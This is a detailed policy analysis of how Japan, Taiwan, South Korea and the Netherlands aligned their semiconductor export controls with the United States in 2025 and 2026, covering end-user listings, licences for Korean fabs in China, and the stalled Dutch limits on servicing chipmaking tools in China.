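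Japan's End User List was growing before Trump returned to office. METI added 60 organisations in November 2022 (METI, *Review of the End User List*, 2022) and 36 in December 2023. The February 2025 revision was similar in size, adding 42 organisations and bringing the total to 748, in 15 countries and regions (METI, *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities*, January 2025).

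Global Trade Alert's *Japan* records that the 42 new organisations came from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. At most 37 can have been in mainland China, since each of the other five places had at least one. Some press reports wrongly called all 42 Chinese.

The October revision was bigger, adding 87 organisations for a total of 835 (METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025), September). METI groups the list by country and numbers the entries continuously, so the entry numbers show roughly where the list grew. Two extracts for researchers, Kyoto University's *外国ユーザーリスト掲載大学* (2025) from February and its successor, *外国ユーザーリスト掲載大学* (2025), from October, give the entry numbers of every listed university.

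Japan's end-user list had at least 89 mainland Chinese entries in February, when the first Chinese university was number 469 and the last was number 557. In October the same two universities were numbers 494 and 595, so there were at least 102. The numbers of the nearest North Korean and Pakistani universities suggest that the whole mainland Chinese section grew by about 14 entries.

That is about a sixth of the 87. Another 26 were added to the part of the list running from Afghanistan to North Korea, and at least 20 of them are Iranian. The remaining 47 were in the last part, which covers Hong Kong, Lebanon, Russia and some of Pakistan. Many of those could be Hong Kong companies, so the share for China including Hong Kong may be considerably higher. Even so, the revision is not a blacklist of Chinese firms.

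The university listings reflect METI's focus on weapons. Nanjing University of Science and Technology joined the list in October for conventional weapons alone, and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics joined for missiles, nuclear weapons and conventional weapons. METI also added conventional weapons to the existing missile listing for Beihang University in Beijing. None of the categories covers the manufacture of advanced chips, so a chipmaker could be listed for links to a missile programme but not solely for being able to make 7-nanometre processors.

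Much of the end-user list's growth from 748 to 835 organisations probably came from the new category, which let METI list organisations whose only known connection is with conventional weapons. The increase is therefore not good evidence that Japan was responding to US actions in 2025.

Japan does ban exports to some named Chinese organisations, under its sanctions over the war in Ukraine. According to METI's November presentation, Japanese companies may not export to 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of them in China. Japan added nine to the group in September 2025. The government can therefore cut off individual Chinese buyers when it considers the reason strong enough. It has not done this to China's leading chipmakers, and it opposed American curbs on one of them, the memory maker CXMT. This supports Allen and Goldston's argument that political choice explains a good part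 of the gap between allied and US controls.

### The item added in February 2026

Japan amended its control list again in stages from 14 November 2025 to 14 February 2026. METI's presentation calls the one new semiconductor item a field-programmable logic device, which is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying it. Hamamoto's summary describes it as modules that can modify programs. The government also revised the specifications for some other integrated circuits.

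METI appears to have added the logic device on its own initiative or with a few partners. Its presentation separates changes that follow regime agreements from those that strengthen controls on advanced technology. The logic device seems to belong to the second group, along with powders of high-entropy alloys (metals made by mixing several elements in similar amounts). According to CISTEC, the amendment's other new item, a machine for making peptides, came from the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons.

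The government made this decision ten months into Trump's term, so unlike the May items, it is very unlikely to be left over from the Biden years. It shows that Japan was still willing to add semiconductor controls. But it covers a kind of chip rather than chipmaking tools, and a Chinese fab could buy the same Japanese tools after February 2026 as before. It is therefore very weak evidence that Japan was still moving toward the American position on tools.

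### China protests, and keeps talking

China's commerce ministry objected to the draft within hours. A spokesperson accused "certain countries" of stretching the idea of national security and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to *China criticizes Japan's semiconductor export control measures* (2025) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) reports that when METI issued the final specifications on 3 April, the Chinese ministry urged Japan to "correct its wrongdoing" and promised to protect China's interests.

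China's 2025 protests were almost the same as its complaint about Japan's previous draft, which TechNode's *China urges Japan to re-evaluate export controls on semiconductors* (2024) reported in April 2024. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the new measures hurt China more than the old ones.

The ministry reacted more mildly to the September listings. It said they had no factual basis, but it also welcomed the removal of two Chinese firms and offered to talk about removing more (CGTN's *China slams Japan adding firms on export control list* (2025)). A month later, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao asked Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to take Chinese organisations off the list promptly, Deep News reported. Japan's checks loosened for the two removed firms, but the list grew for mainland China as a whole, so the removals look more like routine corrections than a concession to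 Beijing.

The two governments had a regular forum for such requests. Their trade ministers agreed in November 2023 to set up an export control dialogue, and officials held its fourth meeting in Beijing on 27 March 2025, according to METI's *Fourth Meeting of the Japan-China Export Control Dialogue* (2025). The Japanese cabinet had approved the new items two days earlier. The fifth took place in Tokyo on 9 September (METI's *Fifth Meeting of the Japan-China Export Control Dialogue* (2025)), less than three weeks before METI announced the 87 additions. At both meetings, officials explained their rules to companies from the two countries and promised to keep normal trade flowing.

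WorldECR's *Japan, China discuss export controls as Tokyo balances US alliance* (2025), from the export-control trade press, describes the September meeting as an attempt to balance the American alliance against trade with China. Japan was also worried about Chinese restrictions on rare metals, which gave it a practical reason to keep talking. This balancing could weaken controls if Japan began to make concessions on listings or licences in exchange for metals, but the published rules show no sign of that. Both meetings in 2025 came just before or just after a tightening of controls, and neither seems to have delayed one.

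China eventually acted against Japan, but it gave reasons other than chip controls. On 6 January 2026 its commerce ministry tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, citing remarks by the Japanese leader that hinted at armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait (MOFCOM, 2026). In February China barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations that it accused of strengthening Japan's military, including a shipbuilding arm of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 on a watch list. It announced further listings in June, again complaining of "remilitarization". Resentment over chip controls may have contributed, but Beijing had tolerated the controls for two years before a dispute about Taiwan led it to impose countermeasures.

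## Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC, and South Korean chip plants in China

In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its list of controlled buyers. The Netherlands has no legal power to list buyers in this way, and Japan had not listed China's leading chipmakers. South Korea's main dispute over chip controls that year was about American rules, because Washington withdrew the permission that Samsung and SK hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers, had relied on to equip their factories in China.

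Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are not exempt from the US rules on foreign-made chipmaking tools, so the rules apply directly to their exporters. A gap in Taiwanese or South Korean law is therefore less useful to China than a gap in Dutch or Japanese law.

### Taiwan's new entries

The International Trade Administration, part of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, updated the ministry's export control list of buyers on 10 June 2025 without announcing the change. Taipei Times (2025) reported that by 14 June the online version included Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, alongside the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The administration confirmed the listings on 15 June.

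Huawei and SMIC were among the 601 entries the administration added from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The additions brought the total to 10,844 organisations and individuals.

Taipei Times wrote that Taiwanese companies need government approval to ship "anything" to a listed buyer, but MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) limits the licence requirement to controlled items. The narrower version is probably right, since it summarises the ministry's own statement. Under that version, a Taiwanese supplier would need a permit to sell SMIC a controlled machine or material, but not an ordinary pump. Customs officers enforce the requirement through inspections, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic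 high technology goods export entity management*. As in Japan, the effect depends on how officials treat licence applications.

Taiwanese companies seem to have lost little business because of the listing. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that they expected only a small impact because they had already reduced their dealings with Huawei and SMIC. TSMC, the most important of them, had stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020 under American rules. As with the Dutch inspection-tool order, the listing is better evidence that the government is willing to write American restrictions into its own law than that it is willing to lose business over them.

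The administration said it had met to review the list and updated it "based on the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations", according to Business Recorder's *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list*. WorldECR adds that the changes drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and of friendly countries. The Security Council has never sanctioned Huawei or SMIC, so Taiwan almost certainly followed the US Entity List in adding them.

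The source of the names does not explain why Taiwan waited until 2025, since the United States had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. TrendForce connected the decision to Washington's warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without a licence would violate US export rules. Taiwan also had its own grievance against SMIC, which its investigators had accused in March 2025 of using a Samoan company as cover to recruit engineers in Taiwan. The ministry's explanation was too general to show which of these mattered more. A US request for the listings is plausible but has not been established.

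Whatever its motive, Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC five months into Trump's term, narrowing one of the gaps Wolf had described to the Senate in 2023. If Trump's treatment of partners was making them less willing to cooperate, it had not yet had that effect on Taiwan.

### How the Korean plants got their tools

Samsung makes NAND storage memory in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. The US rules of October 2022 covered these plants even though an ally's companies own them. Washington at first waived the restrictions for foreign-owned plants, but the companies could not be sure the waivers would last. The South China Morning Post reported that SK hynix had planned to move its main Wuxi production to a newer process, but instead increased the share of its older 21-nanometre lines.

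In 2023 the Biden administration gave the companies a more permanent authorisation through Validated End-User, a programme that began in 2007. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies vets a buyer and its sites in advance. Suppliers can then ship eligible goods, software and technology to those sites without individual licences. After the 2023 expansion, the eligible items included most of the American products that the Korean plants needed, and the authorisation had no end date.

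The Trump administration ended this arrangement on 29 August 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and argued it was unfair because no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. The bureau said it intended instead to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

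The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three companies from the programme effective 31 December: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), which SK hynix now controlled. The bureau expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year, adding 495 hours of work, or about half an hour per application. That estimate omits the main burden on the companies, which could no longer plan on receiving tools that Washington had not yet approved.

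China's commerce ministry objected too, saying that the United States had acted out of "selfishness" and turned export controls into a tool (MOFCOM). Beijing had an interest in the plants because they are in China and supply its electronics industry.

### Yearly licences

The companies did not have to shut anything down. On 30 December 2025, the day before the authorisations lapsed, Reuters reported from two unnamed sources that Washington had granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants during 2026 (The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025)). Two days later, TSMC confirmed that it had received an annual licence for its plant in Nanjing (LexisNexis' *Washington grants TSMC annual approval for US chipmaking tool shipments to China*).

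Under the resulting compromise, a single approval now covers a year of shipments, which is much easier for the companies than applying separately for every machine. But the approval comes with quantity limits, and Washington can change the terms every December. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, describes the licences as allowing certain equipment, but none for expansion or better technology.

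The United States tightened its own rules on an ally's factories and then eased their effect, so this was not slippage by South Korea. The episode matters for alignment because it gave Korean companies a reason to depend less on American suppliers. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Samsung and SK hynix were evaluating etching tools from the Chinese company AMEC for their Chinese plants. Two of the people said the tests had begun about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting American tools in. Both companies denied testing AMEC's tools for use in China. If the report is right, the hedging began before Trump returned to office, though the move to yearly licences would have given the companies more reason to continue. The tests would also be awkward for Washington, because a young toolmaker can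 learn a lot from working in a leading memory maker's fab.

### Upgrades in 2026

In practice, it has been hard to separate running a plant from upgrading it. Samsung and SK hynix together invested 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) in their Chinese factories in 2025, partly to improve their production processes (TechNode, *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China*, 2026). The old authorisations were still in force that year, so this spending is weak evidence about the new system.

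The plans for 2026 and 2027 are harder to reconcile with the policy announced in August 2025. *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (Kwon, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Reuters report that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving their Chinese NAND lines to more advanced products. NAND makers improve their chips mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, and both companies' Chinese plants already make chips with well over 128 layers, the US threshold. The table compares their plans with those of their Chinese rival YMTC.

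| Maker | Main NAND products in 2026 | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Xi'an | About 200 layers | 286 layers |
| SK hynix, Dalian | 192 layers | 240 layers or more |
| YMTC | 160 and 232 layers | More than 300 layers; already makes some 294-layer chips |

Samsung reportedly aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month with the 286-layer design at its Xi'an plant by December 2026, and 40,000 a month by December 2027. The plant makes about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND.

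Samsung and SK hynix both confirmed that they were upgrading and said they were consulting Washington closely. Samsung said it was complying with US rules and was neither expanding capacity nor building a new facility. However, the August 2025 policy ruled out licences for upgrading technology as well as for expanding capacity. According to one of Reuters' sources, SK hynix already had approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had licensed for either company.

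This could be because the companies imported the tools before the authorisations lapsed, are adapting machines they already own, or have received more generous licences than the public policy suggests. Only the last explanation would mean Washington had relaxed its controls, and even then the chips would come from an ally's plants rather than YMTC's.

That distinction is the best argument for letting the Korean plants improve. Kwon cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent and SK hynix's from 20 to 17. If US rules froze the technology in Xi'an and Dalian, YMTC would probably take still more of the market. The counterargument is that advanced production in China leaves more advanced equipment and experienced engineers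 there, regardless of who owns the plants.

### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

Washington has been firmer about expansion. In 2026, SK hynix asked to fill the unused cleanroom at its second Dalian plant with American tools. As an incentive, it offered a large investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, possibly rising to $100 billion over time, and wanted to use revenue from Dalian to help pay for them.

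Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, attended one of the first meetings and seemed excited about the investment. But in late October Kessler repeated that the United States did not want to send China more tools for upgrades or expansion. The department never formally refused the licence. The Treasury, which would also have had to waive restrictions on American investment in China, waited to see what Commerce would do.

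SK hynix argued that putting machines in an existing cleanroom was not expansion, because it would not be building anything new. This is not very persuasive, since the August 2025 policy refers to capacity and the purpose of the plan was to make more chips.

Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (4 December 2026) reported that Solidigm had abandoned the New York project and that the licences for the additional equipment had still not been granted. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. The lack of licences may not have been decisive, since one of Reuters' sources said that a weak NAND market had also contributed, and prices had fallen across all product lines in November.

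The case is still evidence about the United States, because an administration known for making deals could have traded an export control for a very large factory and, up to that point, had not. It is less reassuring for South Korea. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks putting heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, and notes that China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

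SK hynix also needs a separate licence for 2027 to keep its existing lines in Dalian supplied. The two sides were still negotiating it in early November.

### Seoul's own controls

There is no clear public sign that South Korea changed its own controls on chipmaking tools or memory chips in 2025, or that the Trump administration asked it to. The known US requests came before 2025. In 2023, the US asked South Korea to urge its chipmakers not to fill the gap if China banned products from Micron, their American competitor, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the South China Morning Post. That request concerned sales of ordinary memory chips, and South Korea could have met it without changing any export rule. In early 2024, US officials reportedly went further and asked South Korea to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and technology, much as the US already did.

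If that second request was still open in 2025, South Korea's inaction was a stall, but it began under Biden. It also did less damage than inaction by the Netherlands or Japan would have, because US rules already covered many South Korean tools and the high-bandwidth memory that SK hynix and Samsung make. A South Korean rule on the same products would mainly have helped with enforcement, since Korean customs officers, unlike American officials, can stop shipments at South Korean ports.

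## The restrictions on servicing tools in China that stalled

The Netherlands may have caused a more damaging stall. Two senior Biden officials told Bloomberg that the Dutch government had informally agreed to limit the maintenance of chipmaking tools in China, then backed away after Trump won the November 2024 election. If they are right, Washington lost a control because of Trump's victory, before he took office. Their account is the best single piece of evidence that the change of administration weakened allied alignment, but it has serious problems.

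### What happens to a machine without servicing

Servicing means maintenance, repair, spare parts and software support for tools that a fab already owns. Lithography machines need a lot of it. A DUV scanner generates ultraviolet light in a high-pressure laser chamber and sends it through lenses onto a fast-moving wafer. The scanner has to keep the wafer and the patterning plate aligned to within a few nanometres, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), written testimony to a House subcommittee by a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Over time the laser's parts wear out, the lenses age and the moving stages drift. Engineers replace parts and recalibrate the machine, while software measures and corrects the remaining errors.

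A scanner that has drifted by a few nanometres can still print older kinds of chip, but it is much less useful for 7-nanometre chips made by multipatterning, which requires very precise alignment. Losing ASML's engineers would therefore probably hurt China's most advanced production first.

Estimates of how quickly a servicing ban would reduce China's chip output are vague. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that a servicing ban would matter more than a ban on new sales because the tools degrade rapidly. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, says yields (the share of chips that work) would decline within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for the figure. McGuire thinks China likely could not keep its DUV machines running at all without ASML.

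Paul Triolo, an American expert on China's chip industry, was more cautious in Taipei Times (2024) that April. He agreed that the equipment would "inexorably" degrade but expected Chinese fabs to fight "a sort of rearguard action" and look for workarounds. A fab could, for instance, strip one machine for parts to keep another running. The estimate of 12 to 18 months is best treated as a guess about when output would begin to fall, and a fab might keep producing at lower yields for much longer.

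### What American and Dutch rules cover

The American rule restricts servicing based on which fab is involved and who does the work, while the Dutch rule looks at which machine is involved and what crosses the border.

| | United States | Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment covered | Any equipment in an advanced Chinese fab | Equipment on the control list, in any fab |
| What needs a licence | Support by US persons, on site or remote | Export of specially designed parts, software and technology |
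| What falls outside | Work by foreign engineers without controlled US items | Generic parts, and support for unlisted machines |
| Effect by late 2025 | US companies had stopped maintenance at these fabs | ASML was still servicing machines in China |

The Dutch requirement for parts and software dates from September 2023, and in September 2024 the government extended it to ASML's older 1970i and 1980i immersion machines. The foreign ministry confirmed that month that the extension covered machines ASML had already sold to Chinese customers (Taipei Times, 2024).

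That extension also gave the Dutch government more licensing decisions to make. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship these two models. The United States was therefore relying more on Dutch licensing officers just as it was asking them to be stricter about maintenance.

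The Dutch government decides licence applications case by case, so a company that needs a licence may still get one. Klever told the Tweede Kamer in October 2024 that security interests decide the outcome, though the government also considers companies' need for clarity and a level playing field.

The Dutch rule also leaves out some work that the American one covers. In November 2025, the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur showed ASML a list of parts and materials and a list of possible customers. ASML replied that the items were older and generic and needed no licence, according to correspondence Nieuwsuur (2025) published. An American engineer would need a licence to fit the same parts in an advanced Chinese fab.

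McGuire told Congress that allies "largely do not restrict" servicing. This is too sweeping as a description of Dutch law, but it seems about right in practice. McGuire said that in November 2025 allied companies still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC and Huawei facilities. Japan has less legal authority to restrict servicing than the Netherlands, because its controls on services extend only to weapons of mass destruction.

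### The handshake agreement

Fortune (2024) reported that by the spring of 2024 the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before Dutch restrictions began to have an effect that January. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, was due to raise the matter with Dutch officials and ASML on 8 April. Mark Rutte's government was reluctant to make a blanket decision, but Taipei Times expected it to be slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests and quick to deny them.

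By late August, the Dutch seemed to have given way. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the government would not renew some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. The licences apparently concerned ASML's best immersion machines.

On 10 September, the foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning additional restrictions on servicing. This statement and the August report could both be accurate. Dutch export controls apply to products and not to companies, as the government told the Tweede Kamer that autumn, so it could not simply write a rule against maintaining SMIC's machines. But it could refuse licences to SMIC's suppliers without making a new rule. An informal promise to Washington about licensing would fit both the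 August report and the September denial, and would leave very little evidence.

*Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, Bloomberg, February 2025) cites two senior Biden officials who said the Biden administration had reached a "handshake agreement" with The Hague on limiting maintenance in China, but that the Dutch "demurred" after the election. The article does not say when the agreement was reached, which machines or fabs it covered, or what reason the Dutch gave.

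The officials had an interest in presenting the deal as done, because they could then blame the election for the lack of a signature rather than concede that the Dutch might never have fully committed. The Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and Klever had already refused several times in 2024 to tell parliament what the two governments were discussing. The August report is some corroboration, since Bloomberg published it before anyone knew who would win. But it came from the same news organisation and may have come from the same American officials. The Dutch had probably gone some way towards accepting limits, but it is much less certain that they had made a firm promise.

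### Trump's officials ask again

The Trump administration, like Biden's, wanted allied companies to face the servicing restrictions that already applied to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Hawkins and colleagues reported that Trump officials had recently met Japanese and Dutch officials about stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining equipment in China. Biden's team had passed several unfinished priorities to Trump's National Security Council, and a former official said the new team was receptive. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 4.4 per cent after the story appeared.

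Neither ally is known to have agreed. In March 2025, ASML said it would keep providing maintenance in China and would expand its existing service centre in Beijing that year, according to Pandaily's *ASML* (2025). In June, Under Secretary Kessler complained to Congress about allied backfilling but did not name the controls he meant. In *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, van Gerven (2025) suggested that they might include limits on servicing, since the Dutch reportedly still allowed it.

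It is unclear what happened to the licences that were due to expire at the end of 2024, but the Dutch government probably renewed at least some of them. If it had let them all lapse, ASML would have struggled to supply special parts for the best immersion machines, and McGuire would probably not have found allied staff working at SMIC eleven months later. Renewing licences would not mean that Dutch policy had loosened, because there is no sign that the government had previously been refusing them. The move to a stricter policy stalled, and the old one stayed in place.

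The stall continued through 2026. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan had produced no decisive outcome when TechSpot reported that year on US suspicions about ASML equipment in China. US officials also said that ASML had given technological support to SwaySure, a Chinese chipmaker under US export restrictions. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to ask for much more than it had in 2024. By then Congress was considering a bill that would impose servicing limits on allies that did not adopt their own, and the Dutch government openly opposed it.

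Japan was already unwilling to restrict maintenance before Trump won, which makes it harder to attribute the stall entirely to the election. Hawkins and colleagues mention no handshake agreement with Tokyo, and Japan had not restricted its engineers under Biden. When it added new tools to its control list in May 2025, it still did not restrict servicing.

Washington also had ways to act without its allies. McGuire proposed using General Prohibition 10, a US rule against dealing in goods exported in violation of American controls. The Commerce Department could announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some of their equipment illegally, or are likely to make chips in breach of the controls. Any company in the world would then need a US licence to service tools there. TechSpot observed that the administration had not used its power to halt support for restricted Chinese firms.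 Part of the gap therefore remained open because successive US administrations preferred to persuade rather than compel.

### Why the Dutch may have drawn back

The Dutch drew back before Trump had a policy, so they could not have been reacting to anything he had done as president. They also had little reason to expect the American demand to disappear. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in September 2024 that pressure for more restrictions was bipartisan and "whatever happens in November this will stay".

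The Dutch government could still have been reacting to what it expected. It was worried about Russia and feared that a Trump victory would weaken US support for Ukraine. Limiting maintenance would anger China, and a government that is less sure of American protection has less reason to accept that anger. Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, predicted in April 2024 that American leverage over technology exports would probably shrink if the United States played a smaller part in NATO. He made this prediction seven months before the election, so the explanation was not invented afterwards. But his prediction depended on an actual reduction in the American role, which had not happened by November 2024.

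The Dutch may simply have preferred to negotiate with the administration that would be in office for the next four years. An outgoing administration cannot offer much in return for a concession, while its successor will probably ask for the same concession and may offer something for it. If that was their reason, the Dutch were delaying a deal rather than rejecting it. This explanation becomes less convincing as time passes, since there was still no agreement by late 2026.

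The Dutch government still cooperated in part after Trump's election. In January 2025, more than two months after his victory, Klever signed the order on measuring and inspection tools, which cost ASML almost nothing. The government held back the servicing restrictions, which would have been expensive. This suggests that cost influenced its decisions at least as much as Trump did.

ASML had more to lose from servicing restrictions each year, because its worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades was growing. That revenue was €5.6 billion in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. It rose to €6.5 billion in 2024 and €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales, according to ASML.

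The share of this that depends on China is harder to establish. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. On 2025 sales, that would be about €4.7 billion, more than half of what ASML earned worldwide from servicing and upgrades. The estimate almost certainly includes lost sales of new machines. The 2024 request was much narrower, and ASML said at the time that it would not hurt the company. Taipei Times expected the damage from refused licences to be gradual and limited, partly because many of ASML's machines in China were unrestricted.

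ASML's interests are a good explanation for the initial Dutch reluctance, but they do not explain the timing. The company wanted to keep its Chinese customers both before and after the election. Rutte's government had also been trying to stop ASML from moving operations abroad in the same months that Washington first asked for limits.

**Chinese retaliation.** On 4 September 2024, the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. Two members of parliament asked whether China had said this officially, but Klever declined to discuss confidential diplomatic talks (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Xi Jinping had already warned Rutte against "decoupling and breaking links" when they met in Beijing that March.

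Chinese pressure was evidently not enough to make the Dutch reverse an existing control. Despite the threat, they extended their controls to older immersion machines two days after the newspaper's report. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied", according to the South China Morning Post, but the Dutch kept the extension. They also did not relax their rules in mid-2025, when the foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, disclosed that China had again asked them to do so (Gill (2025), in *Trump Aide David Sacks Warns Against Loosening ASML Export Curbs*).

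The threat of Chinese retaliation may have been enough to prevent a new restriction, particularly one on servicing. A ban on selling more scanners limits how fast a Chinese company can grow, whereas a ban on maintenance threatens its existing production lines, so Beijing would probably retaliate harder against a maintenance ban. Like ASML's interests, though, this threat was known before the election, so it cannot by itself explain why the Dutch drew back when they did.

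The Dutch governing coalition collapsed on 3 June 2025, when Geert Wilders's party withdrew along with its ministers, including Klever. A caretaker cabinet governed for the rest of the year. Caretaker cabinets usually avoid controversial decisions, which may have made the talks harder to revive.

But the collapse came about seven months after the election and more than three months after Bloomberg reported that the Dutch had drawn back, so it cannot have caused them to do so. Caretaker status is also not much of an obstacle to licensing decisions, which need no new law. Rutte's cabinet was a caretaker in April 2024, when Taipei Times expected it to go along with Washington. The 2025 caretaker cabinet made a bold decision that autumn when it intervened in the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The government that took over in 2026 had a full mandate and still did not agree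 to servicing limits, restating its case-by-case policy to the Tweede Kamer (2026) in May.

The most plausible explanation is that the restrictions stalled because of both the election and existing Dutch reluctance. ASML's business and the fear of China had always made servicing limits unattractive to the Dutch, who were edging towards them mainly because of US pressure. Trump's victory then gave them a reason, or at least an opportunity, to wait. If so, the change of administration did some harm, but it tipped a decision that was already close. The two former officials' word is still the only direct evidence that the election tipped it.

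A servicing ban could still do considerable harm. If the Dutch had stopped renewing licences at the end of 2024 and the 12-to-18-month estimate was right, yields at China's advanced fabs would have begun to fall in the first half of 2026. McGuire warned that without servicing limits, China might be able to maintain its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future. Chinese firms are working on replacements. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, has been testing a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine at SMIC. The Takshashila Institution considers such prototypes roughly comparable to ASML's machines of the early 2010s, so a ban would still hurt, but less once Chinese fabs can fall back on a domestic machine.

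## The wider equipment curbs that stalled

Servicing was one of several areas where Washington wanted allied controls to match or exceed its own. US officials, members of Congress and their advisers also wanted to keep more immersion DUV machines out of China, stop all chipmaking tools from reaching advanced Chinese fabs, and cut off the components that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. The allies adopted none of these curbs in 2025, but they had also resisted tighter controls when Biden was president.

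In the summer of 2024, US officials warned Japan and the Netherlands that Washington might directly restrict their companies' sales to China, hoping to push both governments to tighten their own rules. Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*, reported that the two governments considered this a draconian overreach, and that by late November they had little interest in aligning further with Biden before Trump returned. The December package still exempted both countries.

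Trump's officials took up the same demands. According to Hawkins and colleagues, some also wanted to tighten the US's own rules, because Biden had blocked shipments to some SMIC sites but left others under case-by-case review.

### McGuire's audit of November 2025

Chris McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025 is a useful year-end review because it compares US and allied controls in four areas. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, advocates much tighter ones, including a ban on selling China any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. Such a ban would also slow China's production of ordinary chips. His acknowledgement that allied controls match American ones in one area is therefore more persuasive than his criticism of them in the other three.

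The table sets McGuire's findings against the position just after the US package of December 2024.

| Area | December 2024 | November 2025 | Gap between US and allied rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools controlled for all of China | US had just added tools; allies had not yet followed | Aligned | Mostly closed |
| Other tools for advanced Chinese fabs | US blocked all tools; allies restricted only some | Same | Stayed |
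| Servicing | US firms had stopped; allied firms had not | Same | Stayed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | US had just blocked many more buyers; allies had not | Same | Stayed, after widening in December 2024 |

The Dutch order of January 2025 and the items Japan added in May closed most of the gap in country-wide controls. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December package, had predicted more Dutch and Japanese controls.

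McGuire still sees a serious gap in the country-wide controls, because Chinese companies can buy immersion DUV machines that are good enough to make advanced chips. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found the same gap in the US rules, which bar sales of the less advanced immersion machines only to particular buyers. The Dutch rule for the older 1970i and 1980i machines is broader on paper, since it covers every Chinese buyer, but the Dutch have let many of these sales go ahead. It is hard to count this as an allied failure in 2025, when Washington had not banned the machines country-wide either.

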